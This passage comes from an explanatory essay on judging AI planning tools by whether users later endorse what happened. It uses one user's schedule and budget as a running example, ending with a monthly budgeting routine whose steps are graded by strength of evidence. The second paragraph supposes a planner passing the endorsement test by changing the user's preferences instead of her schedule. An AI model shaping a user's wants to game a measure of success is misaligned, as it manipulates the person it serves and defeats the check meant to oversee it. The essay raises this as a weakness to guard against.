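where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied those preferences make them with what happened, and ε is how much dissatisfaction is acceptable.

The formula for Colleen's ten free hours can show both the appeal of this test and its main weakness. In January, after some thought, she assigns weights of 0.3 to overtime, 0.4 to study and 0.3 to friends. Her planner keeps proposing six hours of overtime, one of study and three with friends. Under her January weights, that schedule scores 0.35 below the best one, so the planner fails the test if ε is 0.1.

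By December Colleen has got used to the schedule, and her weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The same week is now the best possible one, so D is zero and the planner passes. Perhaps she has discovered that she likes the work, but the planner could also have passed by changing her preferences rather than her schedule.

Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions. The system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and there is a limit on how far and how fast it may move their preferences, compared with how they would otherwise have changed. But nobody can observe how Colleen would have changed without the planner. The right comparison is also disputable, since it could be a year with no help or, in education, a year with a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing with no intervention works badly if someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

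The answer also depends on when someone asks. Colleen might endorse her year in the week of a promotion and regret it a month later, when she fails her course. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure endorsement and which parts of the past people should treat as changeable. Colleen could make a rough check herself by writing down in January what she hopes will and won't change, then rereading it in June. She would still be judging from her point of view in June, but she would have to consider what she had hoped for in January.

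### A monthly routine for Colleen

Colleen could combine several of these designs without rebuilding her planner. On 30 November, before she opens it, she forecasts that she will spend $3,000 in December. She asks herself why December might be unusual, remembers the presents and raises the forecast to $3,250. She writes a budget and asks the planner for comments. It finds a $150 parking permit that she renews every December, which brings the total to $3,400. She takes home $3,900, so she has $500 left.

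She then asks for two workable budgets. One keeps all four Friday dinners with her brother and puts $300 toward the credit card and $200 toward the car. The other skips two of the dinners, which cost $60 each, and puts $320 toward the car. She picks the first and writes down why.

| When | What Colleen does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Makes her own forecast and names a reason the month may be unusual | Good for reducing bias in spending forecasts; deciding first also helped people resist wrong suggestions about meals |
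| 30 November | Asks for missing bills, false beliefs and wrong sums, but not for a new budget | Good for correcting false beliefs; weak for comments on plans |
| 1 December | Chooses between two budgets with a real trade-off | Indirect, from choices between unpleasant noises |
| All month | Has her bank pay the rent and the $300 automatically, and has the planner ask before changing anything else | Indirect, from studies of automatic payments and imagined scenarios |
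| Sundays | Compares the week with her plan and notes why they differ | Weak: 12 students and no comparison group |
| 31 December | Compares both forecasts with what she spent | Untested |
| Every third month | Finishes the whole budget before asking for any help | Untested, but experiments with fractions and chess suggest that practice matters |
| January and June | Writes down what she wants, then rereads it | Untested |

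Nobody has tested the routine as a whole, and Colleen may tire of it by February. If she keeps only one step, it should probably be the forecast, which takes a few minutes and has some of the best evidence behind it.

It also lets her compare both forecasts with her actual spending at the end of the month. Suppose she spends $3,480 in December. Her own forecast was $230 too low, and the one with the planner's correction was $80 too low. One month is too little to judge by, but after a year of these comparisons she would have a fair idea of how well she can forecast without help.
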